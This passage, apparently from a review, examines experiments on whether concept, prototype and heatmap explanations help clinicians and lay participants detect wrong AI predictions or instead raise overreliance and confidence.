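With explanations, clinicians' agreement with wrong predictions rose by 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The interval includes a slight decrease, and it is wide because each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions.

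The interval for the effect includes zero, so the experiment can't establish that explanations increased overreliance. It is, however, fairly strong evidence against a large benefit. If explanations had worked as their designers hoped, clinicians would have rejected many more of the wrong predictions, but the data are consistent with at most a tiny improvement.

If the model was right on 81 percent of the images, the published figures imply that clinicians followed roughly 80 percent of its correct predictions without explanations and 82 percent with them. With explanations, they seem to have become slightly more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, but no better at telling its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

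Chanda and colleagues displayed the strength of the model's evidence so that clinicians could judge when to disregard a prediction. The model counted as certain if it found strong evidence for at least one characteristic, and as uncertain otherwise. But the clinicians' average trust was nearly the same for certain predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Their confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly lower when the model was uncertain (7.69, compared with 7.82).

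The clinicians did not trust stronger predictions more than weaker ones, which is a failure of what Lee and See call resolution. How much this matters depends on how much more often the uncertain predictions were wrong. Still, clinicians in this experiment trusted a prediction just as much when they saw that the model was unsure, which is discouraging for the common proposal that models should signal their uncertainty. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of the field, warns that persuasive but incorrect visual explanations can make clinicians overconfident, and recommends such signals.

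### What the trust ratings measured

Clinicians' trust ratings depended heavily on whether they agreed with the model's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. Agreement rose by 2.4 percentage points in the third round. This would have raised average trust by about 0.07 points, more than a quarter of the total rise, even if clinicians had rated the predictions they accepted and rejected exactly as before.

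Trust was also slightly higher when the model's explanation overlapped more with the clinician's own reasons. Chanda and colleagues compared the characteristics in each explanation with those the clinician had chosen in the first round, using only cases in which both made the same diagnosis. The correlation between overlap and trust was 0.09 overall, 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. The researchers suspect the negative correlation for nevi comes from "melanoma simulator", a label for harmless moles that resemble melanomas. This was the model's most frequent reason for predicting a nevus, and many participants did not accept it.

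It is reasonable to feel more confident when someone else gives the same reasons. But agreement with this model is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent judge would be, because the model learned its reasons from dermatologists and may make the same mistakes.

The explanations' effect on accuracy seemed to depend on experience. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy (examining skin lesions through a magnifying instrument) were the most accurate group when they saw only predictions, and they lost the most accuracy when they also saw explanations. Those who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained the most accuracy. The overall correlation between experience and benefit was only 0.2, but it makes sense that a list of characteristics would help people who already knew how to use it.

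Chanda and colleagues welcome the rise in trust because clinicians are more likely to adopt a system they trust. Somewhat more trust was warranted on these images, because the model was more accurate than the clinicians. With explanations, the clinicians reached 73.2 percent accuracy, but they would have reached about 81 percent by following every prediction. The comparison might come out differently in a clinic, where a dermatologist also knows the patient's history and sees far fewer melanomas than nevi. The explanations were supposed to help clinicians identify the model's wrong predictions, but there is no sign that they did.

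### A follow-up in which accuracy rose

The next experiment on this kind of explanation had a more favorable result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images, first with only the AI's predictions and then, at least two weeks later, with predictions and explanations. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In a subgroup of 25 who took part on site, the rise from 84.0 to 86.3 percent was not significant.

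The paper gives several possible reasons for the difference from the earlier study. The new model was more accurate, at 86.5 percent, and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, so participants had less to read and what they read was more likely to be correct. They also only had to diagnose, whereas the earlier participants had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. However, chance alone may explain the difference, because a gain of 2.8 points is roughly the largest that the first experiment could not rule out.

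The dermatologists did not rate their confidence or trust, so nobody knows whether their confidence rose more than their accuracy did. The researchers instead tracked their eye movements and counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. With explanations, dermatologists averaged 22.7 fixations when they disagreed with the model and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, they averaged 19.6 and 14.2.

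These numbers suggest that a wrong prediction could go unnoticed when a dermatologist makes the same mistake as the model, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. However, disagreement may not be what made people look longer, since difficult lesions could cause both more disagreement and more looking. When the model was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the two rounds, so there is no evidence that explanations led people to look more closely at the images where doing so would have helped most.

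### Prototypes for estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues found a similar rise in confidence in their experiment with ten clinicians and ultrasound images, but these clinicians relied on the model too little. Nine were sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, and one was a doctor training in obstetrics. Each estimated the age of the fetus in 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a chart, so estimating it by eye was unfamiliar to all of them.

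The model was a version of ProtoPNet that sorts images into 13 age ranges, most of them two weeks wide. Nicolson and colleagues pruned weak connections from the network until 34 prototypes remained, and showed clinicians the four that contributed most to each prediction. The top four accounted for 78.5 percent of the model's output on average, compared with 43.1 percent before pruning. Clinicians therefore saw most of what contributed to the model's output, which is more than many prototype explanations can show.

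| Measure | Unaided | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

When the clinicians first saw predictions, their confidence rose and their average error fell by almost eight days, so they had good reason to feel more confident. When they saw explanations, their confidence rose again by 0.06 points on a five-point scale, a statistically significant increase, but the further 1.4-day drop in error was not significant.

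The accuracy result is very uncertain because the study had only ten participants. The changes the paper lists for individual clinicians imply that the average effect of the explanations could be between an improvement of about 4.5 days and a worsening of about 1.7 days. The study was too small to detect a change of this size, so it can't show that explanations leave accuracy unchanged.

Trust did not rise with confidence. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was significant, but both were toward less trust. So the clinicians' extra confidence probably did not come from a higher opinion of the model.

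Nicolson and colleagues separated the four clinicians who found the explanations helpful from the six who did not. The four chose the middle rating less often and chose both 2 and 4 more often. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that these clinicians were using the explanations to calibrate their confidence, like the clinician with explanation A in the imaginary example. If so, their estimates would have to be more accurate when they chose 4 than when they chose 2. A wider spread of ratings alone doesn't show this, since people can become more decisive about the wrong cases.

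### One average, ten different reactions

The average improvement was small because large individual changes partly cancelled out. With explanations, six clinicians made smaller errors and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from a 7.1-day reduction in error to a 4.6-day increase.

One of the two who improved most had stayed within the model's range in 49 percent of her estimates when she saw only predictions. With explanations, this rose to 98 percent, and she wrote that seeing where the model was looking improved her trust and understanding. Another clinician went the other way, from 97 percent to 69 percent, and the average error grew by 4.4 days. The explanations, this clinician wrote, "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". (Nicolson and colleagues do not give the participants' genders, and the pronouns here are for convenience.)

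Both cases are the reverse of overtrust. The first clinician did better because she followed a good model more often, and the second did worse after an explanation discouraged the clinician from following it. Explanations that look implausible can therefore cause harm by making people reject good advice. One sonographer complained that the marked regions often had nothing to do with the test image. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about this gap between human and machine similarity.

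Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.74 between the rating and the reduction in error. But they gave these ratings only after the last stage, so the ratings could not be used to predict who would benefit. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict this either. The correlation should also be treated with some caution, because Nicolson and colleagues tested 47 questions and characteristics in this way, and about two would have looked significant by chance.

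### Too little reliance rather than too much

By the measure that compares the model's error with that of the clinician's first estimate, clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 69.2 percent of decisions with explanations. Among the rest, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance, which implies that clinicians ignored a better estimate in about 20 percent of decisions and moved toward a worse one in about 10 percent.

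The explanations probably didn't cause this imbalance. It was almost as large when clinicians saw only predictions, although it was not statistically significant then. The more likely cause is the model's much greater accuracy. Its average error on these images was 9.4 days, less than half the clinicians' unaided error, so a clinician who hesitated to follow it was usually making a mistake.

They would also have beaten their final average of 14.3 days by copying the model. It would be odd to call this group overtrusting because their confidence rose by 0.06 points. The experiment shows only that confidence rose. Because the ratings were near the middle of the scale, showing that the group had become too confident would require other evidence.

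### Simulated advice on chest X-rays

Physicians in a third experiment accepted a lot of wrong advice, but their confidence did not depend on the kind of explanation they saw. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a statement from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the experiment. Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood led it and recruited 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine.

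Each physician read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from an assistant that was supposedly about as good as an expert. Radiologists had actually prepared the suggestions and explanations, without a model. Each physician received six right suggestions and two wrong ones, and could accept, modify or reject each one.

Prinster and Mahmood randomly assigned the physicians to see one of two types of explanation. One group saw boxes around the regions that supported the diagnosis, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the assistant had found the two images similar. The second type is a prototype explanation, but it is simpler than ProtoPNet's because it compares whole images rather than parts.

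| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The most striking difference is between the rows, with accuracy 59 to 69 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong. The X-rays that came with wrong advice were chosen at random, so the advice must account for nearly all of this drop. Some of the drop comes from losing the benefit of a correct diagnosis and some from the harm of getting a wrong one, but the two can't be separated without diagnoses that the physicians made alone. Still, the physicians who got wrong advice were right only about a quarter of the time on cases they can otherwise diagnose, so they clearly relied on advice they should have rejected.

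The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused this, because every physician saw one.

It does allow a comparison of the two kinds of explanation. Boxes led to better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points lower with boxes, but the difference was not significant. Only about 430 readings had wrong advice, which is enough to rule out a very large difference but not accuracy ten points lower or five points higher with boxes.

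Prinster and Mahmood also measured "simple trust", which combines whether physicians sided with the advice and how quickly they did so. This trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. RSNA quotes Chien-Ming Huang, one of the senior researchers, calling this kind of trust a double-edged sword because it can lead to overreliance.

Physicians took about 19 seconds to assess advice with boxes and 23 seconds to assess advice with prototypes. This suggests that they examined the advice with boxes less carefully, but the extra four seconds could easily be the time it takes to compare a second X-ray rather than look at a marked spot, even with equal care. The prototypes may have slowed physicians down without making them more critical, since they accepted nearly as much wrong advice with prototypes as with boxes.

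The kind of explanation changed physicians' behavior but made no significant difference to their confidence in their diagnoses, the reverse of the ultrasound study's result. Clinicians' reported confidence is therefore a poor measure of how an explanation has affected their decisions.

### The order of the rounds

In the melanoma studies, as in the ultrasound study, everyone saw the explanations last, so some of the changes could have come from practice.

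A study that used no concept or prototype explanations shows how large this problem might be. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays), then reassessed them with an AI system's output. Their confidence changed in 19.2 percent of readings, mostly upward, while their classification changed in only 9.7 percent. The paper acknowledges that a second reading without AI might also have raised confidence, and that trainees may have become attached to their first answer.

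Practice could have raised accuracy in the second melanoma study, just as it could have raised confidence in the first. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians are bad at recognizing medical images they have seen before, so the dermatologists probably did not remember particular moles. But they could still have become used to the task and the model.

A control group that repeated the last round with predictions only would settle the question with little extra work. Showing half of the participants the explanations first would also help, although people might remember what they had learned from them.

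Prinster and Mahmood avoided the problem by assigning people to explanations at random, but to do so they used artificial advice. Some of a real model's mistakes look absurd to a doctor, and its explanations may too. Radiologists asked to imitate a good model will make wrong suggestions that are still plausible and put the box somewhere sensible. The physicians may therefore have had fewer clues that the advice was wrong than a real system would have given them.

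### Evidence of overtrust

The first melanoma study comes closest to showing that explanations cause overtrust. Trust rose and clinicians followed the model more often, but neither their accuracy nor their response to uncertain predictions improved enough to justify the change on individual cases. However, the order of the rounds could have produced the rise, and clinicians still followed the model less than its accuracy justified. The X-ray experiment is much stronger evidence of overreliance, but it provides almost no evidence about whether explanations caused it. The ultrasound study isn't evidence of overreliance or of explanations causing overtrust.

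All three leave open whether explanations make clinicians more confident in their mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, includes one small experiment that addressed this directly. Six clinicians were shown concept scores and prototypes, and their confidence rose whether the model's prediction was correct or incorrect. This resembles explanation B in the imaginary example, or something worse, but six people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

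Heatmaps have produced a similar result in a larger group. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time.

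Researchers have mostly asked clinicians how they feel about explanations. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 explicitly measured trust or confidence, and 24 of those found an increase. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. About two thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated some 60 percent as having a high risk of bias.

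## Concept models whose reasons users can inspect and change

With a concept bottleneck model, users can read the model's reasons, correct a concept and see whether the label changes. The clinicians in the melanoma and ultrasound studies could only read the reasons.

Researchers have mostly tested such corrections without people. Koh and colleagues replaced wrong concept values with the true ones and measured how much more accurate the model became. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that classifies images from captions. A program took images from the classes the model most often got wrong and added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But a real user would have to know the correct class to pick that concept, and would then not need the model. In *Deferring Concept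 Bottleneck Models* (2025), Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that people can tell when a correction is needed and always make the right one.

### From a missed chest stripe to a new label

In the sparrow model that Bogani and colleagues built, each concept has a value between −1 (clearly absent) and 1 (clearly present). A box is blue if the value is positive and gray if it is negative. The model multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total s into a probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow:

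1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

It outputs "Savannah sparrow" if the probability is at least 50 percent. The table shows this calculation for one photograph of a Savannah sparrow, using invented weights and values.

| Concept | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.60 |
| White throat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Crested head | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Warm-colored chest | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
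| Warm-colored eyebrow | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.07 |
| Plain sides | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The total is −0.14, which gives a 47 percent probability of Savannah sparrow, so the model outputs "Le Conte's sparrow". The user sees stripes on the bird's chest and clicks the gray box. The click replaces −0.5 with 1, so the first row now contributes 1.2. The total becomes 1.66, the probability rises to 84 percent, and the label changes to "Savannah sparrow".

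The other five boxes were correct, but their values were close to zero, and the user can neither see nor fix this. If she clicks the blue box for "white throat", its value drops to −1, and a second click restores the original 0.2, so she cannot tell the model that the throat is definitely white.

The new label also depends on what the user entered, so it isn't independent evidence that she was right. If she mistakes a shadow for stripes, her click may turn a correct label into a wrong one that seems to confirm what she thought she saw.

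### Skin specialists with a second opinion

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that gave real users this kind of control. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images of either melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model offered a second opinion based on 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could move a slider for each concept between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and half also saw heatmaps.

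Seven of the 12 specialists used the sliders, on 32 of the 120 images in total. On the other 88 images, specialists agreed with the model 81.8 percent of the time, although it was right on only 70 percent of the images in the study. Furby and colleagues infer that specialists trusted the model too much when they did not intervene. On the 32 images where specialists intervened, they agreed with the model's original label only 65.6 percent of the time, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that interventions bring trust into line with accuracy.

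Neither inference is secure, because the specialists chose where to intervene. They probably did so more often when the label looked wrong, so the labels on the other 88 images would be mostly right. If the model was right on half of the 32 images, for example, it was right on 77 percent of the other 88, and most of the gap disappears. Agreement may have been lower on the 32 images for a similar reason. People who doubt a label are more likely to use the sliders, so the doubt may have caused the intervention.

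The statistical evidence is also weak. The difference between 81.8 and 65.6 percent had a p-value of 0.03 in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.06.

Agreement is also a poor measure of trust, since people may have reached the same answer themselves. Across all 120 images, the specialists agreed with the original label 77.5 percent of the time and were right 78.3 percent of the time. If they chose between two diagnoses, they must have followed about 90 percent of the right labels and half of the wrong ones. They clearly could tell right labels from wrong ones to some extent, and they were more accurate than the model. Half of the wrong labels is still a lot, but the experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of those mistakes they would have made alone. It also had no label-only group, so it can't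 show that concepts caused any overreliance.

Correcting the concepts made little difference to accuracy. Specialists who intervened at least once were right 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.0 percent for those who never did. Their changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's label, and the new labels were generally no better than the old ones. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model gave weight to different concepts than the specialists did.

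### Blackjack players

The second experiment did include people who saw only the label. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 points without going over. A model suggested moves from the second game on. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. A move counted as correct if a published strategy guide recommended it.

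Half of the players had a model that was 98.9 percent accurate on test images. The rest had one that was 81.3 percent accurate, because Furby and colleagues had trained it on a deck in which the aces and sevens looked different. Within each half, groups of 13 saw different amounts of explanation.

| | Agreement, accurate model | Accuracy, accurate model | Agreement, less accurate model | Accuracy, less accurate model |
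|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 79.8% | 84.6% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Label and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Showing concepts raised both agreement with the model and accuracy, with one-tailed p-values of 0.036 and 0.042. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the other, while greater agreement alone would have added about 4.6 points and two to three points, respectively. The concepts may therefore have helped people choose which suggestions to follow, although groups of 13 are too small to establish this.

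Other groups could also change the concepts. Of the 52 players who had this option, 23 used it, on just 60 moves. Players agreed with the model on 86.7 percent of those moves and 77.1 percent of all other moves in the experiment. Accuracy did not rise significantly, and Furby and colleagues conclude that changing the concepts can lead to overtrust.

In the 86.7 percent figure, a player agreed with the model if her move matched any label it had shown, before or after she changed the concepts, so seeing more labels gave her more chances to agree. Agreement with the model's first label was 76.7 percent over the 60 moves, almost the same as elsewhere. Agreement with the last label was 83.3 percent, or four more of the 60 moves. Some players may also have adjusted the concepts until the model suggested the move they already had in mind. In that case, agreement would have risen because the label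 changed to match the player's move.

Players with the accurate model followed it on about 80 percent of moves and would have done better by following it every time, so their problem was underreliance rather than overtrust. With the less accurate model, players who changed concepts were more accurate than players who could have but didn't (84.3 percent compared with 75.7 percent, among those without heatmaps). This is what we would expect if corrections help when there are errors to correct, but each of these subgroups contained fewer than 13 people.

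### Emails and sparrows

The experiments by Bogani and colleagues are much larger and have both of the comparison groups that the skin study lacked. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people identified the two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues assigned participants to four conditions:

- no support;
- the model's label only;
- the label with six concept boxes that participants could not change;
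- the label with six boxes that participants could change.

Each participant judged ten items and received no feedback. The model was right on eight items and wrong on two. The instructions warned that the system could make mistakes, and the five most accurate participants in each condition earned a £5 bonus.

The table shows how often participants were right. Bogani and colleagues do not report every percentage, so figures marked "about" are estimates based on their overall results and the odds in their supplement.

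| | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Changeable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emails, all** | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Model right | about 78% | about 88% | about 87% | about 88% |
| Model wrong | about 66–70% | 55% | 68% | about 63–66% |
| **Sparrows, all** | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Model wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50–54% | 60% |

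The email results are the best evidence so far against the idea that concept explanations generally cause overtrust. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts followed its label 32 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for people who saw only the label. Both groups followed about as many right labels, so the people who saw concepts were better at telling right labels from wrong ones, not just more skeptical.

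The difference was barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.047). The data are compatible with a benefit of roughly 4 to 21 percentage points.

With sparrows, fixed concepts did not appear to offer the same protection. People who saw fixed concepts followed nearly half of the wrong labels, about as many as people who saw only the label. Changeable concepts seemed to help a little, but when the model was wrong, none of the differences among the three groups with AI support was significant.

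Both concept groups were significantly more accurate on sparrows overall than unaided participants, while the label-only group was not. However, the concept groups did not differ significantly from the label-only group, so these results do not establish that concepts are better than a label alone.

### How much overreliance remained

The unaided group shows how many of these errors people would have made without any AI.

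On emails the model got wrong, unaided participants were also wrong about 30 to 34 percent of the time. The label-only group was wrong 45 percent of the time, so the label seems to have added 11 to 15 errors per hundred wrong predictions. People with fixed concepts were wrong 32 percent of the time, which leaves practically no added errors. On sparrows the model got wrong, the error rates were about 31 percent for unaided participants, about 45 percent for the label-only group, and between 46 and 50 percent for people with fixed concepts. Overreliance on sparrows was therefore about as large with fixed concepts as with the label alone.

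These estimates are rough. After Bogani and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the label-only and unaided groups did not differ significantly on the model's errors in either experiment. The unaided sparrow group may also have been unusually attentive. Of the 196 people excluded from that experiment for failing attention checks, 130 came from the unaided group and only 28 from the two concept groups. To fill the gaps, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions rather than at random. Restricting the analysis to the first 400 recruits did not change the results, but it does not correct for the uneven exclusions.

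The comparison between concepts and labels has a different weakness, because the concept groups in effect received a short lesson in the task that the label-only group did not. Everyone in the sparrow experiment saw three example photographs of each species before starting. People in the concept groups also read a definition of each feature, with a picture of the relevant part of the bird, and learned which species each feature suggested. The concept groups in the email experiment similarly learned that a warning or an urgent deadline suggested fraud.

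Some or all of the benefit could come from that lesson rather than from the model's blue and gray boxes. The boxes may even have made people more trusting while the lesson made them better judges, so that the two effects partly cancelled out. Testing a group that received the lesson and the label, but no boxes, would settle this. The experiment does show that the lesson and boxes together did not make people follow noticeably more wrong labels than the label alone did.

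### The third who never clicked

Of the people who could change the boxes, 36 percent in the email experiment and 35 percent in the sparrow experiment never did. The others mostly used the boxes as intended. Counting everyone who could change the boxes, participants in the sparrow experiment changed 33 percent of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5 percent of the correct ones. In the email experiment, they changed 22 percent of the wrong ones and 9 percent of the correct ones. Even the people who did change boxes left about half of the wrong sparrow concepts as they were.

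Whether clicking helped depended on the task. On the sparrow task, people were right 88 percent of the time when they had changed at least one box and 79 percent when they had not. On the email task, the figures were 82 and 83 percent.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the participants who never clicked, accuracy with changeable sparrow concepts rose from 83 to 86 percent, significantly higher than the 79 percent in the label-only group (p = 0.049). When the model was wrong, accuracy rose from 60 to 65 percent. The paper's claim that interactive concepts can outperform a label alone depends on this analysis, which compares the more active members of one group with all members of another. People who click are probably also more careful in other ways.

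Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out participants who never clicked did not produce a comparable improvement with emails. Their supplement weakens this reply. Without those participants, the odds of a right answer, relative to the unaided group, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 with emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 with sparrows. The improvement was smaller with emails, but results improved on both tasks, as one would expect if diligent people do better at both.

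Comparing the same people across different photographs gives better evidence. Among participants who clicked at least once during the sparrow experiment, the odds of a right answer were 2.9 times as high on photographs where they clicked as on photographs where they didn't. Differences in diligence between people can't easily explain that, but differences between photographs might. People are more likely to click when the model has obviously missed a bird's chest stripe, and such a bird may also be easier to identify.

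### Confidence, trust and wrong boxes

Unlike in the two studies of clinicians, concepts did not make people more confident than the label alone did. Confidence in email judgments was about the same in all four groups. When judging sparrows, people who could change the boxes were more confident than unaided participants (a median of 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but neither concept group's confidence differed significantly from the label-only group's.

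Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly among the three groups with AI support. The only difference appeared after Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never clicked. The remaining participants were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 versus the label-only group's 4 for emails, and 4 versus 5 for sparrows. This was only one of eight statements, but it showed a difference in both experiments. Using the boxes shows people the model's mistakes, so a slightly lower opinion of it would make sense.

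Seeing those mistakes can also lead people to reject a correct label. Bogani and colleagues explored this with the sparrow photographs that the model had classified correctly. Among people who could not change the boxes, each additional wrong box multiplied the odds of following the correct label by 0.72, so one wrong box would lower a 90 percent chance of following it to about 87 percent. People who could change the boxes showed no such drop, perhaps because they could fix the mistake and see that the label stayed the same.

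The evidence for this is weak. The estimate of 0.72 could easily be due to chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.59. Only the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), and no photograph had more than two wrong boxes. If the effect is real, it is a drawback of users treating wrong concepts as a warning, as designers want them to.

### Choosing which parts of a photograph to compare

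Users can also change the input to an example-based explanation. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) used a classifier that compares patches of a bird photograph with patches of similar training photographs. It explains its label by showing five training photographs of the predicted species and marking the matching patches, much like a prototype explanation. In the interactive version, users could select which patches of the bird photograph the classifier should compare, then see a new label and new matches. The task was to accept or reject the original label, which was wrong about half the time.

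Eighteen people with expertise in machine learning made 1,400 decisions. They were right 73.57% of the time with the interactive version and 72.68% with the fixed one. When the original label was wrong, their accuracy was 59.39% and 60.13% respectively, so interaction did not help them catch errors. The study had no label-only condition, so it can't show whether the matches themselves helped or harmed.

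In the interactive decisions, users took it as confirmation when the classifier kept its label after they had selected new patches. They accepted 91 percent of right labels that stayed the same, but also 47 percent of wrong ones. When a wrong label changed to the right species, they still accepted the original label 35 percent of the time. When a right label changed to a wrong one, they rejected the original label 25 percent of the time. An unchanged label is a reasonable clue that the classifier is right, since right labels may well be less likely to change, but a classifier can also repeat its mistake.

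### A small study of wild bees

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) also compared concept explanations with a label alone. Participants sorted photographs of wild bees into five species. The explanations named visual concepts such as "fuzzy orange", which participants could not change. Each person saw ten photographs, two of which the model had misclassified. The researchers chose errors where the explanation fitted the wrong species, so this was a demanding test of whether people can reject a wrong label when the reason given for it is plausible.

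People followed 29.27 percent of the wrong labels without explanations and 23.53 percent with them. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people spot errors, but they report no significance test. With 41 people in the group without explanations and 34 in the group with them, the percentages correspond to 24 of 82 wrong labels and 16 of 68. The difference could easily arise by chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 8. The researchers also excluded participants who got fewer than four photographs right, which may have removed some of the people most inclined to follow a wrong label. The result is mildly encouraging and does not support the idea that a fitting explanation makes people much more gullible.

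### Why the results differ

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively use them. This fits the results for overall accuracy fairly well, but not those for resisting wrong labels, where the only significant benefit was in the email task, which was more familiar and had vaguer concepts.

Familiarity with a task probably affects how people use a model's labels in two ways. People who are unsure of themselves gain more from following a good model, and the sparrow participants became more accurate mainly by accepting right labels. But people also need enough confidence to overrule the model. Unaided participants did about equally well on both tasks, with 76 percent right on emails and 73 percent on sparrows, but people were less sure about sparrows. Across all conditions, they chose the highest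 confidence rating for 25 percent of emails and 12 percent of sparrows. An office worker who has read thousands of emails may need only a small reason to reject a label, while someone who learned about Le Conte's sparrows five minutes ago may see the same kind of reason and still defer. That would fit the earlier research on self-confidence that Lee and See reviewed.

How easily people can check the concepts matters more for correcting them. When two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present, they agreed 90 percent of the time for sparrows and 74 percent for emails. People can see whether a sparrow's chest has stripes, but judging whether an email has an "operational tone" is partly subjective. This may be why participants corrected more of the wrong values for sparrows and changed fewer of the correct ones.

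Correcting the concept values must also be able to fix the label. The sparrow model was right on 81.4 percent of test photographs with its own concept values and on all of them with the correct ones. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the dataset assigns the same six values to every bird of a species. The email model was right 92.3 percent of the time with its own values and only 93 percent of the time with the correct ones, so most of its wrong labels would probably have stayed wrong even if every value had been corrected. A participant who fixed every box for a misclassified email might have seen the same wrong label again, which could explain why clicking was associated with higher accuracy for sparrows but not for emails. Similarly, the skin specialists improved the concept values but not the labels. Leakage could cause the same problem in a jointly trained model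 by making the label depend on information that no box displays.

Finally, people have to use the controls, but roughly a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never did, nor did 5 of the 12 specialists or 29 of the 52 blackjack players. Because participants chose whether to correct concepts, none of these experiments can separate the effect of a correction from the effects of who makes corrections and which cases prompt them. Requiring a random half of the participants to check every box before answering would separate these effects.

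## Designs that make the model's errors easier to notice

Designers can make explanations so easy to check that people choose to check them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations often failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, reading a long argument for an answer about a text can take as much effort as reading the text itself.

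### Mazes with a highlighted path

They tested this idea in five maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, and participants had to find the one connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

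The first experiment compared people who saw the path with people who did not, on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The path made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but in the large ones, people who saw it followed clearly fewer wrong suggestions. The paper reports this difference as a model estimate of 1.74 rather than in percentages. If the estimate is in log odds, as its size suggests, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the path (95 percent interval 2.4 to 16).

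The second experiment replaced the highlights with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to trace. People followed more wrong suggestions with written directions than with highlights, and about as many as with no explanation. The directions didn't noticeably increase trust, which they should have done if people took any explanation as a sign that the model was competent.

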